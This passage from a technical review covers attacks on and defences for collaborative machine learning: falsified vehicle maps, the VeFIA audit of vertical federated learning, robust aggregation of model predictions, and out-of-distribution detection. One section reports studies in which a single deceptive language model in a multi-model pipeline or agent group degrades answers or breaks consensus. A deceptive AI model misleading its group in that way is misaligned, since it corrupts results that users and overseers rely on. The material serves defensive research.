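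Defences that compare vehicles with one another can also fail when several attackers take part. Suppose three honest vehicles and four attackers each send a map, with maps from the same side identical and maps from opposite sides 1 apart. An honest vehicle's average distance from the other six is 4/6, or 0.67, and an attacker's is 3/6, or 0.50. A defence that relies on the vehicles closest to the rest would therefore rely on the attackers. He and colleagues call this a pseudo-consensus. Their defence, GLST, adds closer checks of regions where the receiving vehicle is uncertain and a comparison with that vehicle's own features. Against four attackers, it kept an average precision of 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, under a lenient rule for matching objects. GLST assumes that the receiving vehicle is honest.

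Small changes are harder to detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested attacks that move a real vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre per frame. Five existing defences, including ROBOSAC, detected fewer than 13% of them. A new check that examines individual objects detected 58% to 84%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. PRBI was not tested, but it would probably have difficulty detecting these attacks too. A four-metre car that appears half a metre further forward still overlaps its old position by 78%, so PRBI may count it as a match and include the false position in the next reference.

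Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that attackers who adapt to such defences have reduced the defences' success by up to 62%. They also note that manufacturers or service providers typically train these models centrally and then distribute them to the vehicles. The experiments therefore show how shared prediction can fail, but provide little evidence about the effects of joint training.

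### Recomputing a secret sample

Small changes cause the same difficulty between companies. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called VeFIT, in which a data party slightly alters its records and its bottom model so that its embeddings stay close to those an honest party would send but cause the top model to make wrong predictions. When the data party did this for every prediction, accuracy fell by an average of 34.5 points across four datasets.

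Three earlier detectors, which look for statistically unusual embeddings, were barely better than chance at flagging false predictions. In a test where half of the predictions were false, 53% of those they flagged were false, compared with the 50% expected from flagging at random. They missed about 71% of the false predictions. Their designers built them to detect poisoning during training, which tends to leave larger traces.

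VeFIA, a defence by Huang and colleagues, recomputes some of the embeddings and compares the results, rather than judging whether an embedding looks normal. The task party is not allowed to see the data party's records, so the recomputation starts in a trusted execution environment on the data party's own machine. This environment, also called an enclave, is an isolated area of the processor that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. An outside party can verify which program runs inside it through remote attestation. Pelta uses the same kind of hardware for a different purpose, to hide a model's first layers from the machine's owner.

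The audit works as follows:

1. Before joint training, the enclave computes a hash of the data party's records and stores it in encrypted form. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. After training, the task party tests the model's accuracy through the enclave, which then stores a hash of the approved model.
3. For each batch of predictions, the data party computes all the embeddings in the usual way on its fast, untrusted hardware.
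4. Meanwhile, the task party secretly sends the enclave a random selection of customer IDs from the batch. The enclave loads those customers' records and the model, and checks both against the stored hashes.
5. The enclave runs the first layers of the bottom model, and a coordinator, an outside company with powerful computers, runs the rest.
6. The task party compares the recomputed embeddings with those it received. If any differ, it can stop the service and reclaim its fees.

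The system uses a coordinator because enclaves are slow, sometimes six or seven times slower than ordinary computation. The parties train the first layers to pass on as little private information as possible, so that it is hard for the coordinator to reconstruct customers' data from what it receives. This lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on average.

On the predictions it checked, VeFIA caught every falsified embedding and raised no false alarms. An exact comparison should achieve this if both computers round numbers the same way. If they rounded differently, the task party would have to tolerate small differences, which an attacker could exploit.

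### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a data party falsifies 5.4% of its predictions and that the task party checks $n$ predictions, each chosen independently. All the checks miss with probability $0.946^n$. For a 99.99% chance of catching at least one false prediction, the task party needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.946} \approx 165.9$$

or 166 checks. The number hardly depends on the size of the batch. VeFIA never checks the same prediction twice, so Huang and colleagues use a slightly different formula. With $N$ predictions, a falsified share $K$ and a checked share $W$, the chance of detection is

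$$1 - \binom{N-KN}{WN} \Big/ \binom{N}{WN}$$

For a batch of 15,000, this formula gives 165 checks instead of 166.

The number of checks VeFIA can make depends on the model. VeFIA chooses $W$ so that the enclave and coordinator finish their sample just as the data party finishes the whole batch. The reported overhead of 0.56% is the average gap between these two running times. Customers therefore hardly have to wait for the audit, but the figure excludes the extra work the enclave and coordinator do.

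VeFIA can check more than a third of the predictions from small models that process tabular data, but fewer than one in 200 from image models. Huang and colleagues calculated the values in the table's last column, and the chances of detection follow from the shares checked.

| Data | Batch size | Share checked | Chance of catching 1 false prediction | 10 false predictions | 100 false predictions | False share for a 99.99% chance |
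|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 34% | 98.5% | Over 99.9% | 0.11% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | 0.011% |
| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 0.4% | 4% | 34% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 0.4% | 3% | 30% | 16.2% |

Huang and colleagues' main claim is that VeFIA detects an attack with 99.99% probability once the data party falsifies more than 5.4% of predictions. The 5.4% figure is an average of four measured thresholds, which range from 0.01% to 11.2%, and it describes none of the datasets well. On the two image datasets, VeFIA makes only about 52 and 74 checks, which would detect tampering with 5.4% of predictions about 94% and 98% of the time.

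The measured thresholds also look too favourable. On CIFAR-10, the measured threshold was 11.2%, but the formula gives 16.2%. The formula is exact for random sampling, so the experiment probably had too few repetitions to distinguish 99.99% from the 99.8% that the formula gives at 11.2%.

VeFIA would almost certainly catch an attacker who wants to ruin the bank's predictions, because that requires falsifying many of them. A fintech that sells approvals to a few applicants is harder to catch because it needs to falsify only a few predictions. With a table-based credit model, each false embedding would still carry a 34% risk of discovery, which might be enough to deter a company with a contract to lose. With a large image model, the fintech could falsify ten predictions in a batch and escape detection 96% of the time. The task party could improve its chances of catching false predictions by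 accepting some delay and checking more, or by concentrating its checks on the most valuable decisions.

The sample must also stay secret until the data party has sent its embeddings. If the data party could tell which records its enclave was loading, it could send honest embeddings for those records and false ones for the rest. Huang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, in which a machine's owner infers what an enclave is doing from traces such as timing. They also assume that the coordinator does not collude with the data party, since a dishonest coordinator could falsify the evidence. They suggest several independent coordinators but have not built such a system.

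### What a passed audit confirms

A match shows that the data party ran the approved model on the registered record. The check would expose a replayed embedding, because the enclave would compute a different one from the applicant's own record. It would also expose an embedding that the attacker generated by search, or a record that the attacker altered after registration.

But the hash does not show that the record was true when the data party registered it. Huang and colleagues argue that a data party has little reason to falsify records that early, because it does not yet know which ones the parties will use for predictions, and because false data would lower the model's accuracy in training. That argument applies to widespread falsification more than to a few targeted changes. A company that altered the records of 20 friends among 100,000 customers would hardly affect the model's accuracy,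 and every later audit would confirm the false records.

New data are a more common problem. Huang and colleagues' main example is a bank that decides within moments whether to approve a card payment, using information from a payment company. Much of that information describes what the customer has just done, so it cannot be in a dataset that the enclave hashed before training. The enclave would have to register new records as they arrive. By then the payment company knows whose payment is being decided, and it could register a dominating input instead of the true data. To detect this, the bank would need evidence from another source, such as a record signed by the shop or by the customer's phone.

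## Combining predictions when some model holders lie

A bank that cannot verify another company's records can instead use federated inference to compare several models' answers to the same query. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) examines how the server should combine the answers when some are false.

In this setting, the server sends a query $x$ to $n$ models, and model $i$ returns a vector $h_i(x)$ with a probability for each of $K$ classes. For each query, up to $f < n/2$ of the models may return arbitrary probabilities because of a dishonest owner, an intruder or a software fault. The server does not know which answers are false. The affected models may also change from one query to the next, so a model's past record does not help identify them. In the harder tests, whoever controls them knows how the server combines the answers.

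Unlike a false embedding, a false probability must lie between 0 and 1, and the server can reject anything else. A single liar can therefore move the plain average for a class by at most $1/n$.

### One false answer among five

Suppose five banks each estimate the probability that an applicant will repay, and the server approves the loan if the combined estimate is above 0.5. Four banks answer honestly, and their estimates average 0.59. The fifth lies and returns 0. The plain average of all five is then 0.47, so the server refuses a loan that it would have approved using the four honest estimates alone.

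A coordinate-wise trimmed mean treats each class separately. It sorts the $n$ values for the class, discards the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest, and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{p_{(f+1)} + p_{(f+2)} + \dots + p_{(n-f)}}{n-2f}$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value. With five banks and one liar, three values remain. The table shows two groups of honest banks with the same average.

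| Honest banks | Their estimates | False estimate | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In close agreement | 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| In disagreement | 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

When the honest banks agree, trimming removes the 0 and the 0.62, and the server approves the loan. The liar could send a less extreme number to avoid removal, but any value that survives trimming falls between two honest values, so it can do little harm. When the honest banks disagree, trimming removes the 0 and the 0.90. The remaining estimates average 0.48, so the server refuses the loan even though it has discarded the false estimate.

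### The margin the server needs

Earlier work had proved that the trimmed mean stays close to the average of the honest answers. A classifier needs more than that, because it reports the class with the highest probability and a tiny change can alter which class that is. Dhasade and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three models and a small number $\varepsilon$:

$$h_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad h_2 = (0, 1, 0), \qquad h_3 = \big(\tfrac12,\; \tfrac12 - 3\varepsilon,\; 3\varepsilon\big)$$

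Their average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, which favours class 1. The estimate $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon, \tfrac12, \varepsilon)$ is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ away and favours class 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), the estimate is (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), and the distance between them is 0.014. Reducing $\varepsilon$ further brings the estimate arbitrarily close to the average, but the estimate still favours the wrong class.

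Their main theorem therefore compares the estimation error with the margin, the difference between the two highest probabilities in the honest average. The error depends on how much the models disagree. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the average of the answers that all $n$ models would give honestly. The disagreement $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the models' probabilities for the class on which they differ most:

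$$\sigma_x^2 = \max_{k}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big([h_i(x)]_k - [\bar h(x)]_k\big)^2$$

The share of queries on which the liars can change the answer is then at most the share for which

$$\text{margin} \;<\; C\,\sigma_x, \qquad C = \frac{2\,(\sqrt{\kappa n} + \sqrt{f})}{\sqrt{n-f}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{6f(n-f)}{(n-2f)^2}$$

The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ limits how far the trimmed mean can be from the average of the remaining honest answers. The term $\sqrt{f}$ accounts for the honest answers that the lies replaced. If the two errors add up to less than half the margin for every class, the leading class stays ahead.

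With 17 models and 4 liars, $\kappa$ is 6 × 4 × 13 / 81, or about 3.85. The factor $C$ is then 2 × (8.09 + 2) / 3.61, so the margin must exceed about 5.6 times the disagreement. A margin cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing when $\sigma_x$ is above about 0.18. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of liars among 17 models.

| Liars | $\kappa$ | Margin needed, as a multiple of $\sigma_x$ | Largest $\sigma_x$ with any guarantee |
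|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 3.85 | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 11.4 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 432 | 59 | 0.02 |

The bound is conservative. Suppose that 16 of the 17 models give an applicant a 0.9 probability of repaying and one gives 0.1. The disagreement is 0.188, so the theorem offers no guarantee. But if the holders of four of the 16 send 0 instead, trimming leaves eight estimates of 0.9 and one of 0.1, which average 0.81, and the answer doesn't change. The server can't check the theorem's condition for a query under attack, because it doesn't know which answers are honest. It can measure typical margins and disagreements on test queries that all the holders answer honestly.

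Experiments by Dhasade and colleagues support the general relation. They varied how unevenly the training data were divided among the models, and the trimmed mean made fewer errors under attack as the ratio of margin to disagreement rose. The theorem covers only the errors that liars add. If the honest models' average already gives the wrong answer, a large margin makes it harder for liars to change that answer.

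### Honest specialists

Trimming can also make predictions worse when nobody lies. Suppose that 17 hospitals combine their predictions and only four have ever treated a certain rare disease. For a patient who has it, those four give the disease a probability of 0.9 and five similar diseases 0.02 each. The other 13 hospitals give it 0.02 and the five similar ones 0.196 each. The plain average gives the rare disease 0.23 and each similar one 0.15. A trimmed mean set up for four liars discards the four experienced hospitals' predictions for the rare disease and gives it 0.02.

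*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes the same point about groups of language models that each see part of the evidence, where an honest member may be an outlier because it saw something the others did not. In Dhasade and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with very uneven data, discarding outliers lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Plain averaging was 77.9% accurate, the trimmed mean 74.0%, and the median of each class's probabilities, which discards even more, 65.0%.

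### A trained combiner

A neural network can learn a better way to combine answers than averaging, for example by giving more weight to certain patterns of confidence. But it can also learn to rely on patterns that a liar can imitate, so Dhasade and colleagues apply adversarial training to the combiner, using false answers instead of small changes to an image. The liars can completely replace up to $f$ of the $n$ probability vectors but cannot change the rest.

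Their combiner is a DeepSet, a type of network whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. A small network $\rho$ converts each answer into a hidden vector, the combiner averages the hidden vectors, and a second small network $\mu$ turns the average into class probabilities:

$$\phi(z_1,\dots,z_n) = \mu\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \rho(z_i)\right)$$

The server trains it on labelled examples that it holds itself, which in the experiments were 10% of the training data:

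1. It collects the honest answers of all $n$ models to an example.
2. It selects between 1 and $f$ models at random and replaces their answers with random probabilities.
3. It adjusts the false answers by 50 gradient steps to raise the combiner's loss, and keeps them valid probabilities.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with other selections of models and updates the combiner to reduce the highest loss it found.

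The main obstacle is the number of possible selections of liars. With 17 models and up to 4 liars, there are 61,489 selections if order matters and 3,213 if it does not. Dhasade and colleagues give this reduction as their reason for using a DeepSet, and found that sampling 300 selections per step was enough.

The count probably overstates the saving. The search in step 3 can already assign any false answer to any selected model, so the order of the liars doesn't matter even for an ordinary network. The more important benefit is likely that $\rho$ processes every answer in the same way, so what the combiner learns from a false answer from model 3 also applies to the same answer from model 12. The disadvantage is that the combiner has no information about who sent which answer, so it cannot learn to give more weight to a hospital that is reliable on a rare disease.

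At prediction time, the server replaces the plain average of the hidden vectors with a trimmed mean. It could also do this in training, but every step of the attack would then have to pass through the trimming, and training is already slow. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the combiner's training time from about one minute to 86 minutes, which is manageable for a few organisations that train one combiner.

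A second theorem extends the margin condition to this combiner, with an extra factor for how strongly the two networks amplify changes in their inputs. The proof assumes that each entry of the hidden vector depends on the probability of only one class, which is not true of most networks, so the constants in the bound are unreliable. The qualitative argument for trimming is sounder. If all the honest models agree exactly, trimming removes all the liars' influence, whereas the liars can still shift a plain average of hidden vectors.

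### The strongest inverted attack

Dhasade and colleagues tested six attacks, including a new one they call the strongest inverted attack, in which each liar puts all its probability on the most likely wrong class. In the white-box version, the liars find this class from the server's combined answer before the attack. In the black-box version, each liar uses only its own model's answer.

The class that the liars choose affects whether their attack succeeds. Suppose 13 honest models give an image average probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", and four liars each give one class a probability of 1. An existing tactic is to target the least likely class, here "ship". The plain average is then 0.38 for "cat" and 0.31 for "ship", so the attack fails. If the liars choose "dog" instead, the average is 0.54 for "dog" and 0.38 for "cat", and the attack succeeds. With 13 honest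 models and four liars, an attack on plain averaging succeeds whenever the honest models' margin between their top class and the liars' class is below 4/13, or about 0.31.

The main experiments used 17 models, 4 liars and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The table shows how trimming and adversarial training affected the combiner. Each figure is the percentage accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, with the standard deviation over five runs.

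| Combiner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 46.0 ± 3.9 | 47.4 ± 3.1 | 76.4 ± 1.9 |
| Trimming | 47.0 ± 3.8 | 67.0 ± 0.7 | 76.7 ± 2.2 |
| Adversarial training | 48.6 ± 6.7 | 65.1 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.9 |
| Both | 51.4 ± 2.2 | 68.0 ± 0.8 | 77.5 ± 1.2 |

On AG-News, the total gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, trimming alone accounts for 19.6 of the 20.6 points gained, and adversarial training, which takes most of the computation, adds the remaining point. The CIFAR-100 column also seems to come from a different experiment. It matches the results given elsewhere for more evenly divided data, whereas in the main comparison, which uses the same level of unevenness as the other two columns, the full combiner reaches 63.7% under the same five attacks. The clearest case for using both protections is CIFAR-10 with very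 uneven data, where each alone raised accuracy from 32% to about 36% and the two together raised it to 43%.

### How large the gain is

Dhasade and colleagues (ICLR 2026) claim that their combiner improves accuracy by 4.7 to 22.2 points over existing rules. These figures compare the full combiner with the best of four simple rules under the most damaging of six attacks. The four rules are the plain average, the trimmed mean, the median of each class's probabilities and the geometric median. The sixth attack, which the table above leaves out, is projected gradient descent on the false answers. The combiner was trained against this type of attack, and most of the gain depends on it.

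| Data | Six attacks: best simple rule | Combiner | Five attacks: best simple rule | Combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.8 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.9 | 49.6 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| AG-News | 55.3 | 77.5 | 74.1 | 77.5 |

Without projected gradient descent, the gains shrink to 2.1, 1.4 and 3.4 points. A real attacker would use its best method, so resistance to gradient attacks is worth having. But two results raise doubts about how well the gradient attack worked.

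Simple arithmetic shows that the most damaging lie against plain averaging puts all the probability on the honest models' runner-up class. The strongest inverted attack does nearly this. It can choose a different class only when the liars' own honest answers would have changed which class came second. Yet plain averaging had an accuracy of 42.7% on CIFAR-10 under this attack and only 24.6% under projected gradient descent. The gap seems too large for that exception to explain. The gradient attack may have used values that are not valid probabilities, in which case the simple rules may be better than their scores suggest.

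On AG-News, the combiner was 83.2% accurate under projected gradient descent but only 77.5% accurate when the liars all named the class least similar to the current answer. Projected gradient descent searches over all possible answers, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as one fixed answer does. Tripling the number of steps did not lower accuracy, which Dhasade and colleagues attribute to the limited space of valid probabilities. It could equally mean that the search got stuck, so a better attack might bring accuracy below 77.5%.

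The combiner's advantage is clearer on CIFAR-100 with very uneven data. Even without the gradient attack, it beat the best simple rule by 9 points with 3 liars among 10 models, by 6 with 4 among 17, and by 8 with 5 among 25. On AG-News with equally uneven data, it was 3 points worse than the best simple rule, although its results varied by 9 points between runs.

Dhasade and colleagues also compared the combiner with CoPur, which they applied to the models' raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Liars who reversed and enlarged their scores reduced CoPur's accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost to chance. Raw scores have no upper limit, so part of the combiner's advantage comes from accepting only probabilities. With no liars, CoPur was 2.5 points more accurate than the combiner on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

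### Groups of language models

Language models can take part in federated inference in much the same way if the server combines their probabilities for the next word or word fragment. *When to Ensemble* (2025) notes that models divide text into different fragments, so the server must first translate their probabilities into a shared vocabulary. Most tests of dishonest members involve systems that exchange scores or written answers instead of these probabilities.

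Scores are the simpler case. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models that grade another model's answers on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Panels usually average their grades, which lets one faulty judge distort the result. *RoPoLL* instead uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' grade vectors, so a single distant vector has little influence, as in CoPur.

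The experiments used panels of three judges and replaced each judge's grades with false ones up to half of the time. When the false grades were extreme but within the scale, the geometric median had about 19% less error than the average. When the false grades could lie far outside the scale, it had up to about 1,000 times less error, but a server could get much of that improvement by rejecting grades outside the scale.

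A panel of three tolerates one faulty judge at a time. If each judge fails independently 30% of the time, two or more fail together on 22% of the answers, and the geometric median offers no protection on those. The honest judges also tended to make the same mistakes, and their grades had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. By Acharya and colleagues' formula, three judges with a correlation of 0.5 reduce random error only as much as 1.5 independent judges would. At that correlation, even a much larger panel could not do better than 2 independent judges.

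*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies the same rules, medians and trimmed means, to the scores that evaluators give to answers in an open network, where some evaluators may be malicious.

Written answers are harder to protect because a server cannot sort and trim arguments as it can with numbers. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested a system in which three models answer a question, three more revise the answers, and a final model writes the reply. One deceptive model among the six lowered the system's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general question answering, from 49.2% to 37.9%, which removed the entire benefit of using several models.

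In the most severe case tested, the system answered multiple-choice questions about a long text. The final model received none of the text, and each of the others received only part of it. A single deceptive model reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the final model scored alone. The set-up resembles the example of the hospitals with the rare disease, because each model had information that the others could not check. Deception reduced accuracy less when the final model was larger, and defences that needed no labelled examples recovered most of the lost accuracy. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

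Some groups have no server and must agree among themselves. Classical theory shows that agreement is possible if fewer than a third of the members misbehave, all members can communicate directly, and the rest follow a suitable procedure. Language models do not reliably follow such a procedure. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether groups of openly available Qwen3 language models could settle on a common number, and agreement collapsed with a single malicious member. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found similar failures well within the range where theory allows agreement. Filtering out extreme proposals before the models saw them restored agreement when every model could communicate with every other, so the classical rules still help if ordinary software enforces them.

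*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports a much more favourable result, in which groups of seven language models could still solve school mathematics problems with up to six malicious members. The tasks may explain the difference. An honest model can check a solution to a mathematics problem and ignore six wrong ones, but it has no such check when the task is only to agree on a number. Agreement alone is also a poor measure of success, because a group can agree on a wrong answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore measures each model's accuracy before and after the discussion, along with the accuracy of the majority vote.

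### Queries that mislead the honest models

Trimming and the trained combiner protect against false answers to an honest query, but not against a query that misleads the honest models. If an applicant alters an application so that all 17 banks' models wrongly predict repayment with probability 0.9, the disagreement is zero and the margin is 0.8. Under the theorem, four liars cannot change that answer, even though it is wrong.

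Using several models may still help, as long as they fail on different queries. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands an altered input if more than half of the models still answer it correctly. Suppose an alteration fools each of 17 models with a probability of 0.3. It fools a majority 4% of the time if the models fail independently, but 30% of the time if they all fail on the same inputs. According to the same paper, models with overlapping training data acquire common biases, so full independence is unattainable. Adversarial examples that transfer between models make the problem worse, because the attacker can look for alterations that fool many models at once.

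An applicant who works with a few dishonest banks needs even less. Suppose that 13 honest models give the applicant a 0.2 probability of repaying, and that four banks falsely report 1. The plain average is 0.39, and the server refuses the loan. If the applicant can alter the application to raise the honest estimates to 0.35, the average becomes 0.503 and the server approves the loan, although every honest model still predicts default. A trimmed mean would stop this attack because the honest predictions are close together. It would be less reliable if the alteration also spread them out, because the dishonest banks could then change the result more easily.

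## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

Several honest models can also agree on a wrong answer to an unaltered query if their training data contained nothing like it. A classifier has to assign every input to one of the classes it learned, and it may do so with high confidence. An attacker can exploit this by submitting an unusual input, without computing a perturbation.

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways, which *FOOGD* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, a known class appears in new conditions, such as a familiar disease on a scan from a new machine. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class absent from the training data, such as a new disease. The model should diagnose the familiar disease but decline to diagnose the new one. A detector that flags everything unusual would wrongly reject the new machine's scans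 of the familiar disease.

The term "out-of-distribution detection" usually refers only to finding unknown classes, which is how Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They distinguish it from selective classification, in which a model abstains on a difficult input of a familiar kind.

### What joint training changes

A disease that one hospital has never treated may be common at another hospital in the same training group. A shared classifier that covers all the group's diseases should identify it at any hospital, but a personal classifier that covers only one hospital's diseases can at best decline to classify it. FOSTER, a detection method from 2023, treats every class that a client lacks as unknown to that client. FOOGD treats a class as unknown only if no client has it, so the two methods' detection rates refer to different tasks.

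Setting a threshold is also harder because no party sees all the data. Suppose a city clinic's scanner produces images so clear that the model gives 95% of them a top-class probability of at least 0.90, while only 70% of a rural clinic's images reach that level. If the model declines to classify images below 0.90 at both clinics, it rejects 5% of the city clinic's ordinary images and 30% of the rural clinic's.

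### Scores and thresholds

The simplest measure of familiarity is the highest class probability. A second measure, the energy, uses the raw scores $h_i$ that the network computes before it converts them into probabilities:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{h_i(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is often 1. Lower energy suggests a more familiar input. Suppose a network gives one image raw scores of 8, 2 and 1, and another 3, −3 and −4. Both images get a top probability of 0.997, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Their energies differ, at −8.0 and −3.0.

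Other detectors compare the input's feature vector with those of the training examples, for instance by measuring its distance to the nearest class average. In a federated system, the clients would have to share those averages, which could reveal something about their data.

Every score needs a threshold. Suppose a detector uses the highest probability. Of 20 images from known classes, ten score 0.99, nine score 0.90 and one scores 0.50. Five images from unknown classes score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.90 accepts 19 of the 20 known images (95%) and one of the five unknown images (20%). Researchers call the second percentage the FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

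The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. In the example, the known image scores higher in 87 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Neither measure reflects how rare unknown inputs are. If they make up 1% of 10,000 queries, the detector in the example declines 80 of the 100 unknown inputs, but it also declines 495 ordinary queries. If a hospital sent every declined case to a doctor, 86% of those cases would be ordinary.

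### FOSTER: other clients' classes as practice material

A model detects unknown inputs better if it has practised on some during training, but a client seldom has suitable examples. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing*, use the classes that other clients hold. Privacy rules out sharing the images, so FOSTER creates artificial feature vectors instead:

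1. Each client trains a feature extractor and a classifier on its own classes, and the server averages the clients' parameters into a global model.
2. The server trains a generator, a small network that turns a class label and random noise into a feature vector that the global classifier assigns to that class.
3. Each client downloads the generator and produces vectors for the classes it lacks.
4. The client fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's vectors and keeps only those in the low-probability tail, to get more varied examples.
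5. The client trains on its own images as usual, with an added penalty for favouring any class when it classifies a generated vector.

The client does not answer a query if the highest class probability is too low. The clients do little extra work because the server trains the generator and the vectors are much smaller than images.

The penalty has a sign error as printed. It would fall without limit if all the raw scores rose together, so training could reduce it without making the classifier any less certain. FOSTER follows an earlier method called outlier exposure, whose penalty for $c$ classes is

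$$\log \sum_{i=1}^{c} e^{h_i} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} h_i$$

and is lowest when all the scores are equal. This is probably what Yu and colleagues meant.

The experiments divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with three classes each, and CIFAR-100 among 100 clients with ten classes each. They also used STL10, a small collection of photographs, and DomainNet, whose images range from photographs to drawings. The unknown inputs came from other collections, mostly of textures and scenes. The table gives the AUROC. The VOS method creates artificial outliers from a client's own data.

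| Training data | Highest probability | Energy | VOS | FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.895 |
| STL10 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.767 |
| DomainNet | 0.687 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.696 |

The energy score did worse than the highest-probability score on three of the four datasets, although it did better in the worked example. VOS needs many examples to estimate where a client's data end, and these clients had few. FOSTER's lead was smallest on DomainNet, where clients differed in image style as well as in classes.

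Without the fourth step, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.865, lower than with the highest predicted probability alone. FOSTER also relies on classes being unevenly spread across clients, because if every client held every class, the generator would have no missing classes to imitate. Such unevenness reduces robustness in adversarial training.

### FOOGD: estimating where the data lie

FOOGD doesn't need examples of unknown classes. It learns where the clients' feature vectors are dense and declines inputs that fall elsewhere. For this, each client trains a score model, which estimates the gradient of the log density of the feature vectors $z$:

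$$s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$$

This vector points towards denser regions and tends to be longer where data are scarce. If the features were a single number $z$ with a standard normal distribution, the score would be $-z$, so a typical input at 0.5 would have a score of length 0.5 and an unusual one at 4 would have a score of length 4. FOOGD rejects any input whose score is longer than a threshold.

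The rule can fail. Suppose two classes form clusters around −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. There are almost no data at 0, but the pulls toward the two clusters cancel there and the score is zero, so the detector would accept the input. The region where this happens is narrow, since the score's length is already 2.2 at 0.1, but an attacker who has the model could search for such points.

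A client trains the score model by adding random noise to a feature vector and having the model predict the direction back to the original. This works poorly where data are sparse, so FOOGD also generates feature vectors from the score model and penalises any difference between their distribution and that of the real ones. The server averages the clients' score models in the same way as the classifiers. This averaging is supported only by experiments, because the average may differ from the score of the pooled data even if every client's model is exact. The pooled score at a point depends most on the clients with the most data nearby.

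A separate component deals with known classes in new conditions. The client changes the appearance of each training image and adjusts the feature extractor so that the altered and original images have nearly the same distribution of features. Matching distributions rather than individual pairs of images is meant to keep the features varied.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and very uneven data. The new condition is a change in brightness, and the unknown images are scenes from the LSUN collection. FedRoD is a personalised training method. All columns except the last are percentages.

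| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, changed brightness | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 68.0 | 65.4 | 83.4 | 0.581 |
| FedAvg with FOOGD | 75.1 | 73.7 | 35.3 | 0.912 |
| FedRoD | 91.2 | 89.9 | 48.0 | 0.810 |
| FOSTER | 90.2 | 88.7 | 47.4 | 0.774 |
| FedRoD with FOOGD | 93.5 | 92.7 | 33.0 | 0.918 |

Even the best method accepted a third of the unknown images at the threshold that kept 95% of the known ones. The brightness test was mild, since plain FedAvg lost only 2.6 points. A harder test used PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The clients trained on three of these styles and classified the fourth. Adding FOOGD raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 79.9% for FedAvg and from 75.4% to 83.5% for FedRoD, but accuracy on sketches was 51% at best.

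Adding a score model to an unchanged FedAvg model raised the AUROC from 0.581 to 0.885. Liao and colleagues describe this improvement as slight, but it is over nine tenths of the gain from their full method, FOOGD. The rest of the method still reduced the share of unknown images accepted from 51% to 35%. For a group that already has a trained model, adding a score model would be an easy first step.

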